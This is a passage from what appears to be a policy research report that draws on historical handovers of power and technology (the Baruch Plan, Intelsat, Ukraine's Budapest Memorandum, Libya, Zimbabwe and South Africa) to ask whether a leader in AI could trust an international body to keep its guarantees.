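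Scholars disagree about whether to offer such rulers an amnesty. Some think the threat of prosecution deters atrocities, while others think it prolongs wars by giving rulers a reason to fight on. *The Justice Dilemma* finds evidence for both effects. It reports that since 1998, civil wars have lasted longer when the ruler has a record of atrocities. Prorok, in a dissertation on civil wars between 1980 and 2010, similarly argues that leaders who bear responsibility for the war itself may prolong a losing war in the hope of a victory that would save them from punishment.

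Not everybody accepts that the threat of prosecution keeps rulers in office. The political scientist Michael Gilligan built a model in which an international court deters some atrocities without prolonging any ruler's time in power, because other states refuse asylum only to rulers who would then surrender to the court. Krcmaric replies that the model assumes a host can shelter such a ruler without consequences, which was untrue of Nigeria. The threat may affect rebels differently. In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim (2024) finds that rebel leaders implicated in serious abuses are more likely to seek exile when their home government is more exposed to international law, but that they have fewer places to go.

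Even governments that favour an amnesty cannot easily make it believable. A court that has not charged a ruler can still do so after he leaves office, and one government's promise does not bind the next. A review of Krcmaric's book in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) accepts that there is a trade-off but resists the conclusion that accountability has to be sacrificed. Taylor's victims would probably agree, because the promise that was broken would have let a man responsible for widespread atrocities escape trial.

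### Elites who write the rules before they leave

Democracy gives the poor majority the power to tax the rich, which worried thinkers from Aristotle to James Madison (Albertus and Menaldo 2013). If the majority used that power freely, elites who allowed elections would soon lose much of their wealth. Using worldwide data from 1972 to 2008, Albertus and Menaldo's article *Gaming Democracy* found that democracy brought more redistribution only where the old elite was politically weak during the transition, for instance because it faced a revolution. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy avoided a constitution written by the outgoing elite. The result held for three different measures of redistribution.

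Their later book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, uses data going back to 1800 to examine the protections that outgoing elites write into constitutions. These include favourable electoral systems, appointed legislators, legal immunities, special constitutional courts and a requirement that any change win a large majority. Unlike a promise of good behaviour, such rules can hold even when the new majority wants to break the bargain, because it may lack the votes.

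Chile, one of the book's two main case studies, shows how long this can last. Pinochet's regime adopted a constitution in 1980, a decade before he left the presidency. The constitution required large majorities to change important laws and filled some Senate seats by appointment, which helped right-wing parties block reforms. Pinochet stayed on as head of the army until 1998. Chile agreed to abolish the appointed seats only in 2005, and voters rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023.

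Pinochet's protection from prosecution was less durable. The constitution could not bind the British police who arrested him in London, and Chile's Supreme Court stripped him of his immunity in 2000, after he had returned home. He died in 2006 with cases still pending but no conviction. He had left the presidency at 74, so a promise that mostly held for ten or fifteen years was very valuable to him, but a state would need one that lasted much longer.

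The main difficulty with this research is separating the effect of a constitution from the effect of the power behind it. An elite strong enough to write the rules may also be strong enough to resist taxes without them, through the informal influence that Acemoglu describes. Albertus and Menaldo try to separate the two with instrumental variables, which are differences between countries that are assumed to affect redistribution only through the constitution. Their results depend on that assumption, which is very hard to check. The answer matters to a leader in AI because a handover might leave it with a good charter but none of the power that made the charter effective.

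The harm at stake here is mainly redistribution, and the promise was often kept for many years. But the data can hardly show whether elites wanted protection out of fear or greed. Requiring a two-thirds majority for new taxes can prevent the confiscation of every farm, but also a modest tax for schools. An elite that insists on this rule might fear the confiscation or simply not want to pay the school tax. Keeping the promise can also do serious harm to everyone else. Albertus and Menaldo open their book with South Africa, where many people now demand radical redistribution even if it means losing their democracy.

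### How far an international AI body resembles these recipients

A new AI body would most resemble a young democracy whose old elite wrote its constitution, because the leader could help write the body's rules before giving anything up. In Forethought's draft treaty, America's 52% of the votes would serve much the same purpose as Chile's appointed senators. But Chile's old regime also kept control of the army for years. Robert Mugabe, as a rebel leader in what is now Zimbabwe, said he would rather have the army and no seats in parliament than a majority while his opponent held the army. The equivalent for AI would be to care less about votes than about who can switch on the data centres.

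Outside guarantees would be much harder to arrange for a handover of AI than for a civil war settlement. According to Walter, a guarantor needs an interest in keeping its promise, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show its resolve, such as troops already on the ground. Britain could meet these conditions in a small African country, but a body with a monopoly on frontier AI would be much harder to punish, and if all the major powers joined it, nobody of comparable strength would be left outside. Forethought's plan leaves out China, which would be strong enough to pressure the body, but the United States would be very unlikely to ask China for protection.

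Powerful states may not want a guarantor. Fortna found that peacekeepers were much less likely to go to countries with large armies. She also found that India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines resisted peacekeeping in their own civil wars while sending troops to missions elsewhere. The United States would probably be at least as reluctant to let foreigners guarantee its safety. It might accept observers more readily, and they could at least warn a former leader early that the body was breaking its word.

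The research on exile applies better to people than to states. The head of an AI company could move abroad after a handover, though few places might be safe if the body had members everywhere. A promise not to prosecute executives for past decisions could make them more willing to give up control. If they expected that promise, it could also make them more reckless beforehand, just as safe exile seems to have made atrocities more likely. A country cannot move abroad, so if the body turned against the United States, most Americans would have to live with the result.

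The people in these studies also had worse alternatives than a leader in AI does. Many of the fighters faced a destructive war they could not be sure of winning, and many of the rulers and elites faced revolt, whereas a leader in AI can simply refuse to hand over control. So a guarantee that persuaded exhausted rebels might not persuade the US government.

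## The Baruch Plan and Intelsat: a leader shares a technology with an international body

The United States has faced a similar choice before. In 1946 it offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb to an international authority, but the talks failed. In 1964 it shared its lead in communications satellites through an international body called Intelsat, where it held most of the votes for nine years and then gave up its majority. It had not lost a war or faced a revolt in either case, and it could have kept what it had.

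### A plan to put atomic energy under one owner

At the end of 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but American officials did not expect this to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of the country's wartime science, thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build one. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project that had built the bomb, thought 20 years was more likely. If the monopoly was going to end soon anyway, the United States would lose less by trading it away.

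In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its most senior officials, to draft a policy. Its members included Bush, Conant and Groves. A panel of five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave the committee technical advice. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the panel. The consultants concluded that inspection alone could not prevent countries from building bombs. Many of the steps in making fuel for a power station are also steps in making a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended.

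The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and the plants that turned the ore into bomb material. A country that ran such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would have no stockpile of bombs, and it would spread its plants around the world. The consultants thought a government that seized the plants on its territory would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to go to war or to seize the plants on their own territory. The United States would therefore have a fallback once the system was complete, but not a much better one than other major powers had.

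### Who would be exposed first

At first the consultants said little about how to get from an American monopoly to the Authority, but Acheson's committee insisted that they add a section on the transition. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet side stronger. Groves wanted to show where Americans would stand if somebody "suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants reluctantly agreed, because they thought a plan written around distrust would put other countries off.

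A section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed that the international Authority start by surveying and taking control of raw materials everywhere. It would take over the American bomb plants, laboratories and stockpiles later, on a schedule negotiated by governments. Bomb-making facilities would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would still be ahead if the plan broke down. The committee's covering letter, in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), described at least four points at which the United States would disclose information and stated that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset.

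These stages protected the United States only until the last one. The consultants accepted that nearly all of the American advantages would be gone once the system was fully running. As in the theory of staged transfer, the delay did not change what the leader could do at the end.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made two main changes. After mining executives objected to international ownership, he proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, which could leave mines in national or private hands. He also added penalties, up to and including war, because he thought the consultants had designed little more than a warning system. The UN Security Council would decide on the penalties. Each of its five permanent members can normally veto such a decision, but Baruch wanted no veto in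 atomic cases. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable, but Truman approved them.

In a speech on June 14, 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that once the control system was working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its know-how. He said a country would not give up a winning weapon without "more than words to reassure it". He was describing a commitment problem, but he distrusted governments that might secretly build bombs and showed little concern about what the Authority might do to the United States.

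Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreign officials while the United States still had its bombs.

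Neither side changed its position in the following six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Soviet delegates asked what assurance they had that the Americans would ever destroy their bombs. The Americans answered that they would do so when the safeguards gave security to all, but never specified the conditions further. In July, during the talks, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

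On December 30, 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it did so in 1948. The commission's talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

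### What the Americans feared and what they wanted to keep

American officials mainly feared that the Soviet Union would cheat. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. The bomb mattered more because the army had shrunk. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on arms control, later wrote that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". These fears were about a rival state breaking its promise to obey the rules, rather than the international body breaking a promise to protect the United States.

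Americans also worried about giving away atomic secrets. Senators repeatedly made Truman promise not to release atomic information before safeguards existed, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 made them more anxious. Pollsters found less support for international control when their questions mentioned the secrets of the bomb. It is hard to say how much people feared what the Soviet Union would do with the information and how much they liked being the only ones to have it.

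There is much less sign that American officials feared being outvoted. In 1945, when governments were writing the UN Charter, the United States insisted on a veto in the Security Council. Officials did not want the UN to send American forces into action without American consent, and they doubted that Congress would give so much power to an untried organisation. A year later, the United States offered to give up the veto in atomic cases, even if it was the accused country.

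The simplest explanation for the American offer is that the United States expected to win the votes. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, notes that most members of the UN General Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. In 1948 the Assembly endorsed the American plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. If so, the Baruch Plan is poor evidence of how a leader behaves when it fears the recipient.

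The friendly majority did not last. The UN had 51 founding members, and by 1971 it had more than 130. That year the Assembly gave China's seat to the communist government in Beijing over American objections. If the United States had given up its bombs and relied on a friendly majority to protect it, it could have been outvoted 25 years later without any government breaking its word.

Some people did think about the Authority's power, but it was a minor theme in the American debate. The UN commission's second report, in 1947, proposed that the treaty itself fix how plants and stockpiles were spread among countries, because the Authority could not be trusted with a decision that affected everyone's security. The consultants had also warned that large numbers of foreign inspectors would be as "obnoxious" to Americans as to anyone else.

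It is also unclear how much the United States was willing to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical plans for international control can win wide support, but that some of this support may be cynical. In their account, the administration had lost any hope it had for international control by mid-1946. A government risks little by making an offer it expects the other side to reject, so the later months of the talks are almost no evidence of what the Americans would have accepted. Those who expected the American monopoly to last for decades also had a reason to hold out for their own terms. The earlier work of Acheson's committee is better evidence of its members' fears, because they were arguing in private about a plan they thought might happen.

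Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Even a perfect guarantee for the United States would probably not have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union would still have had its own reasons to refuse.

### The Soviet fear of a hostile majority

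The Soviet Union had no bomb to hand over, but under the plan it would have had to stop its own bomb project, give an outside body power over its uranium and let foreigners run plants on its territory. That body would have answered to governments that mostly sided with Washington. Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet delegate, called the body a trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable majority. The vote of 40 to 6 suggests he was right about the majority. Gromyko predicted that an international owner would interfere in countries' internal affairs and eventually act arbitrarily.

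The Soviet Union, which was behind in nuclear technology, is a clearer example than the United States of a country fearing the body that would receive control. Its main legal protection was its UN veto, which Baruch proposed to remove in cases where the punishment might be war. Secrecy also protected it, because foreign inspectors could have reported how weak the Second World War had left it. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

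Fear was probably not the only Soviet motive. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and refusing the plan allowed them to finish it. A country has much less reason to accept somebody else's controls if it expects to catch up in three years rather than 20.

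Better protection might have changed the Soviet answer, but nobody tested this. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have explored what this meant. The argument might then have moved from the veto to the exact powers of the control body, a less sensitive subject.

### Britain's lost share

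Britain handed over atomic knowledge in return for a promise. It was the first country to start a concerted bomb programme, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, but the war left it short of resources, so it paused the work and moved its experts to the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed in 1943 to cooperate on atomic energy, and a year later they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

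Roosevelt died in April 1945. Truman accepted the idea of "full and effective cooperation" that November, but the following April he told the British that this covered only basic science and that the United States would not help them build or run atomic plants. The main reason was that the agreement could not stay secret under the UN Charter or alongside public talks on atomic control. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which outlawed the kind of cooperation the British thought they had secured.

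Britain's wartime sharing of nuclear knowledge with the United States fits the argument about handovers better than the Baruch Plan does. Britain gave its knowledge first, the United States became far stronger, and American decision-makers changed. The United States then shut Britain out of its nuclear work. The two governments remained close allies, which suggests that goodwill between countries may not be enough to protect a promise of continued cooperation. But Britain had a good fallback, because its scientists could go home and use what they knew, and it tested its own bomb in 1952.

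### Intelsat: a majority that was open to renegotiation

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962 to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. The United States could have built one alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before there was an international agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

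The US government wanted partners anyway. It hoped to beat the Soviet Union quickly in the space race and gain more influence in developing countries, and imposing an American system on the world would have undermined both aims. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from getting a monopoly. And satellites were of little use without ground stations abroad, which foreign governments would have to build or permit.

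The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the interim terms that Intelsat's members signed in 1964. Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The system was expected to cost $200 million, so the American share came to $122 million. Forethought explains that the quotas reflected forecasts of telephone traffic. These included long-distance domestic calls, so calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American figure.

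Countries that joined later could together hold no more than 17% of the quotas, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%, which was enough to win ordinary votes.

Important decisions at Intelsat, such as budgets and the choice of satellites, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member's share. The United States therefore needed some European support, but the other members could never reach the total without the United States. For some urgent matters, the margin fell to 8.5 points if there was no decision after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so with their help the United States could overrule Europe. Comsat also managed the whole system.

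These terms favoured the United States, which agreed in return to renegotiate them within a few years. The 1964 treaty called for a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969. Any new terms had to safeguard members' investments and give all members a chance to help set general policy. The report had to consider whether an international staff should run the system, so Comsat knew early on that it might be replaced.

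The conference opened in Washington in February 1969, when Intelsat had 67 members (Comsat 1969). The permanent terms took effect in February 1973. They limited every country to 40% of the votes on the governing board, however much it used the system. They also created an assembly in which all members had an equal voice (SNAC, *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*). Management was to pass from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. The United States had wanted to keep the ban on separate regional satellite systems, but the new agreement included a procedure for setting them up.

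### Why the United States accepted less

Other countries' growing use of satellites explains only part of the loss. Under the 1964 rules, the American share could not have fallen below 50.6%, however many countries joined. The members had to write a new rule to bring it down to 40%.

The others could not force that rule on the United States. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, the permanent terms needed approval from two thirds of the member states, which together had to hold at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the permanent terms alone. The interim terms, which had no expiry date, would then have stayed in force and preserved the American majority.

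Intelsat is therefore best described as a case where the United States agreed to dilute its own control. Forethought notes that the United States expected from the start that the permanent terms would be worse for it. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate even though it could have dragged out the talks indefinitely. Refusing would probably have hurt its interests, because Intelsat was meant to win other countries over, and those countries supplied the ground stations and much of the traffic.

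The change on regional systems comes closest to a broken promise, because the 1964 treaty set the goal of a single global system and required the permanent terms to respect it. The new agreement kept the language of a single system but allowed for exceptions. But the United States signed the new agreement and remained the most powerful member, and nobody confiscated its investment, punished it or shut it out.

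Competition eventually ended Intelsat as an international body. It faced rival domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Rich countries needed it less, and after the Cold War the United States cared less about using satellites to win friends. The members turned it into a private company in 2001. The United States had protected itself well against being outvoted, but its votes lost much of their value as other ways to carry telephone calls appeared.

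### How much power changed hands

Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a leader will give up a majority voluntarily, but the United States gave up very little power by doing so. The satellites mostly carried telephone calls and television, and armed forces built their own systems. Intelsat's members shared the inventions from its contracts, but the treaty exempted rockets and launching, which had obvious military uses. American firms also kept their skills. Hughes Aircraft, for instance, won the contract for the Intelsat IV satellites. When France and West Germany built a satellite of their own, they still needed an American rocket to launch it in 1974. If every other member had turned against the United States, it would have lost money and some prestige.

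The Baruch Plan would have taken away the weapon that Americans were counting on to offset the Soviet army. Because that was a large shift of power, Powell's condition for bargaining to fail implies that a deal required an even larger gain from avoiding an arms race. Intelsat shifted almost no power, so a modest gain was enough for a deal.

The two arrangements also differed in when each side would benefit. Under the Baruch Plan, the Authority would have taken control of raw materials early, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would have given up its bombs late. The Soviet Union would therefore have made its main concessions before it received its main benefit. Intelsat gave both sides something at once. The allies got satellite service, access to the technology and a say in decisions. The United States got a working system that reached every continent by 1969, in time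 to broadcast the moon landing. When the United States lost its majority four years later, it had already received much of what it wanted, so it depended less on how the others would treat it.

The leader's options if things went wrong are harder to compare. Under the 1964 terms, a member could leave Intelsat at three months' notice, and the United States could have built another system. Under the finished atomic plan, the United States could have seized the plants on its soil and used its experienced engineers, but so could any other country that had plants and engineers. The Authority would have had no bombs, which would have limited what it could do to a former leader, while an AI body that ran the most capable models would be more dangerous.

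Forethought borrows Intelsat's interim terms and weighted votes for its proposed AI body, but the power at stake would be much closer to that in the Baruch Plan, and perhaps greater. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional atomic weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious plateau. A former leader might therefore have become safe again by rebuilding a modest atomic arsenal, but could still be far behind after rebuilding last year's AI.

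## Ukraine, Libya, Zimbabwe and South Africa: what became of written guarantees

The Baruch Plan never took effect, and the United States had little to fear from Intelsat. Rulers in Ukraine, Libya, Zimbabwe and South Africa gave up things that mattered much more to them, such as nuclear weapons or control of the state. Most received written promises, and enough time has passed to see how long each promise lasted.

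### Ukraine: assurances from the country that took the weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, it left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the world's third-largest arsenal. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. About 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers remained (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025, *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear*). In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would pay for the uranium with fuel for Ukrainian power stations, and the United States would pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. The last warheads left in June 1996.

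Ukraine received its promise of safety in the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, Britain and the United States on December 5, 1994. The text, in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), has six points. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from the threat or use of force against it, and not to use economic pressure to make it serve their interests. They would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would ask the UN Security Council to help it. If questions arose about these commitments, they would consult.

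So nobody promised to defend Ukraine against an ordinary invasion, and the text set no penalty for violating the memorandum. Ukraine had demanded stronger guarantees, as Euromaidan Press (2014) notes. The English title uses "assurances", which diplomats treat as weaker than guarantees, but the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian versions use the ordinary word for guarantees. Russia received the weapons, was one of the three countries making the promise, and could use its Security Council veto to block the only outside help the memorandum mentioned.

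Russia seized Crimea and instigated fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014, then launched a full invasion in February 2022. Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, but Russia did not attend. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and later sent large amounts of weapons, none of which the memorandum required. But the US government ruled out sending troops when the full invasion began, which Sinovets attributes largely to Russia's nuclear weapons. The other two signatories were therefore least able to act against the one country Ukraine needed protection from.

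Historians still argue about whether Ukraine could have used the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Moscow controlled the launch codes, as King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained* explains. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, describe a special telephone line on which the leaders of the four former Soviet republics with nuclear weapons were supposed to agree on any launch. Russia's president allegedly gave himself the right to skip the call in an emergency. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked for a button that would block a launch, but his specialists could not build one. He shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missiles in Ukraine, who was not supposed to obey Moscow without it. If the general was loyal, Kravchuk could stop a launch, but he had no way to order one.

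But Ukrainian troops had custody of the warheads, and Ukrainian factories had built many of the missiles. Time reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the codes within six months to a year. Some of the short-range weapons may not have had electronic locks. In The Ukrainian Week's *Ukraine’s leadership should have fought to keep its tactical nuclear weapons*, General Mykola Filatov, who once commanded a missile division in Ukraine, particularly regrets the loss of these short-range weapons.

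Breaking the codes would have helped only for a while, because warheads need maintenance and eventually replacement, and Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor extract plutonium. It got no further than a feasibility study for an enrichment plant, and its economy was shrinking fast. Ukraine therefore probably gave up the chance to build a working deterrent over some expensive and isolated years, rather than one it already had. Under Forethought's plan, a country with encrypted AI models in its data centres would be in a similar position, with the files but too little of the key to run them.

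In the early 1990s, few people in Kyiv expected a major war with Russia, and Sinovets and Budjeryn find that Ukraine's leaders gave surprisingly little thought to deterrence. Ukraine would also have lost Western aid and cheap loans if it had kept its nuclear weapons. In the second half of 2014, 49.3% of Ukrainians wanted their country to have nuclear weapons again, compared with a previous high of 33% in 1994.

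### Libya: promises made mostly by word of mouth

Libya never had a nuclear weapon. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear programme, his chemical weapons and his longer-range missiles. By September 2004 all the nuclear material and equipment he had bought on the black market had left the country.

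Qaddafi's negotiators asked for non-aggression pacts and other guarantees, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of the talks. The Americans and British replied that Libya would have to disarm first. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) reports that Qaddafi asked a senior CIA officer whether he could trust President George W. Bush, and the officer said yes, if Qaddafi disarmed. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, promised by telephone that both governments would respond positively. Bush said in public that leaders who gave up weapons of mass destruction would find "an open path to better relations".

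In a joint letter of June 26, 2006, Britain and Libya each promised not to threaten or use force against the other's territory or political independence. Britain also promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons (Nguyen, 2006, *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances*). The United States had no plans for a similar agreement. No court or third country guaranteed the commitments in the letter.

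In 2011 Qaddafi tried to crush a revolt, and the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. American, British and other aircraft attacked his forces, and in October rebels captured and killed him.

*They Will Laugh at Us* concludes that Britain and the United States both broke their word. The case against Britain is stronger because it had promised in writing not to use force, though it could point to the UN's authorisation. By mid-2006 the United States had lifted most sanctions, restored full diplomatic relations and taken Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, which was much of what it had openly offered. It had never promised to protect Qaddafi from his own people. But he had disarmed only after becoming convinced that Washington no longer wanted to overthrow him, and less than eight years later it helped overthrow him. According to the Wilson Center's *Giving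 Up on the Bomb*, Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said that one of his father's hardest considerations in 2003 had been the risk that the West might one day support an uprising.

President Obama and his advisers barely discussed the 2003 bargain when they decided to intervene in Libya. A few junior staff warned that countries such as Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion soon moved on. The advisers who favoured intervention were thinking about an imminent massacre and the region's pro-democracy protests, and they may have been right to put these first. Still, concern for reputation cannot protect a promise if the people deciding whether to break it are not thinking about their reputation.

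Libya's nuclear programme would probably not have saved Qaddafi. In her account for the Wilson Center, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes it as a series of failed initiatives. In 2003, Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme thought they were five years from a bomb, which she considers unrealistic. She also found that many Libyan officials felt cheated as early as 2005 and 2006, because the economic benefits and international respect they had expected were slow to arrive.

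Iran and North Korea cited Libya as a warning against giving up nuclear programmes. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* quotes Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who compared the West's inducements to "giving a child candy or chocolate". In 2016 North Korea's state news agency said that Qaddafi and Saddam Hussein had met destruction after giving up their nuclear programmes. It is hard to tell how much the example changed either government's mind. North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, and Iran was already enriching uranium before Qaddafi fell, so both had reason to welcome an example that justified what they were already doing.

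### Zimbabwe: seven years for the seats and ten for the farms

The white minority in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain in 1965 rather than accept black majority rule. The war that followed killed at least 20,000 people directly, according to CITE's *The Lancaster House Conference 1979*. By 1979 the country had a black prime minister, but white members held 28 of the 100 seats in the lower house and could block a wide range of laws. That autumn, Britain brokered a settlement between the government and the rebels at Lancaster House in London.

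The conference's report, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for a separate roll of white, Asian and mixed-race voters. For seven years, changing this required a unanimous vote of that house, so a single white member could block it. After that, 70 votes would be enough, and the 20 white members would need 11 others to block a change.

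The same unanimity rule protected property and other basic rights for ten years. The government could take land only for certain purposes, such as settling farmers on under-used land, and had to pay adequate compensation promptly. Owners could challenge the amount in the High Court and take the money abroad. White farmers owned much of the best land, which colonial governments had taken from black farmers, so the clause made it expensive to undo that injustice.

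Inside the country, the courts could enforce these terms, and so could the white members with their votes. Britain lost its legal authority at independence in April 1980 and could then do little more than withhold aid.

Both promises held for their full terms, and Parliament changed the rules soon after each one lapsed. It abolished the white seats in 1987. In 1990 it replaced adequate and prompt compensation with "fair" compensation within a reasonable time and stopped courts from overruling the amount. Large-scale seizures began only in 2000, when Robert Mugabe's government faced its first serious challenge at the polls. Most of the country's more than 4,000 white commercial farmers lost their land within a few years. A regional court ruled for some of them in 2008, but Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and its neighbours later suspended the court.

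The end of the ten-year term removed a legal obstacle to the seizures, but the government had no strong political reason to take the farms until long afterward, so the expiry alone did not cause them. Britain had helped pay for land purchases in the 1980s, but in 1997 a new British government wrote that it had no special responsibility for the cost.

A unanimity rule could not protect people the government was willing to attack. Between 1983 and 1987 its troops killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where a rival party was strong. The constitution guaranteed those civilians the right to life under the same ten-year unanimity rule that protected the farms, but nobody enforced the guarantee, so the government did not need to amend it. The farmers may have been safer in those years partly because the country needed their exports.

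### South Africa: weapons that nobody inherited

South Africa is the only country that has built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it (Möser 2025, *Disarmament dividend*). F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, had the country's six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh dismantled in 1990 and 1991. He disclosed this only in March 1993, a year before the election that brought Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) to power. Even Mandela had not known before the disclosure, according to an analyst quoted by Inter Press Service.

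Many people suspect that the white government gave up its nuclear weapons because it did not want the ANC to have them. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* reports that de Klerk denies this, and adds that the end of the Cold War had made the bombs less useful. van Wyk and Möser (2019) emphasise domestic and regional causes, along with events in Eastern Europe. *Disarming Apartheid* describes pressure from sanctions and embargoes. Whatever the motive, giving up the bombs meant that the white government did not have to rely on the ANC's promises about how it would use them.

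Destroying the technology is thus an alternative to handing it over. It removes the danger that the recipient will use the technology against the leader, but it also gives up whatever the two sides could have gained by sharing it. South Africa lost little by destroying its bombs, because bombs do not make a country richer. But deleting the best AI models would destroy much of the wealth that made the deal attractive.

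An AI leader with a close rival would also give that rival the lead by destroying its models, whereas South Africa had no nuclear competitor in its region. Destruction is easier to verify for bombs than for software. Inspectors could compare South Africa's uranium with its production records, but a developer that deletes a model may have kept a copy. Even South Africa's destruction was incomplete, because the government kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs under international inspection. The ANC inherited that uranium and a country with people who knew how to use it. A leader in AI might sensibly destroy only its most dangerous models and hand over the rest.

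De Klerk's government could not destroy the state, so it had to hand it over and rely on promises. The interim constitution of 1993 promised amnesty for politically motivated crimes, protected property and gave large minority parties a share of the cabinet for five years. It also listed 34 principles that the permanent constitution had to follow. A new Constitutional Court had to check the text against them, and in 1996 it sent the first version back for changes.

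A 1995 South African law made the promise of amnesty more conditional. People had to apply individually and fully disclose what they had done, and a committee turned down most of the roughly 7,000 applications, many of them from prisoners whose crimes it did not consider political. But former officials were safer than the law suggested, because prosecutors brought very few cases against those who were refused or never applied. For victims, this broke the promise that people who did not tell the truth could face trial. In 2025 the government set up an inquiry into whether its predecessors had blocked such cases.

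South Africa's property promise has lasted longer than Zimbabwe's did. The permanent constitution allows expropriation in the public interest, including for land reform, but requires compensation that is "just and equitable". Changing this clause takes the votes of two thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. The ANC had those votes from 2004 to 2009 but didn't change the clause. In 2021 it tried to amend it to allow expropriation without compensation, but got 204 of the 267 votes it needed. A law signed in January 2025 allows the state to pay nothing in some cases, though owners can still ask a court whether that is just.

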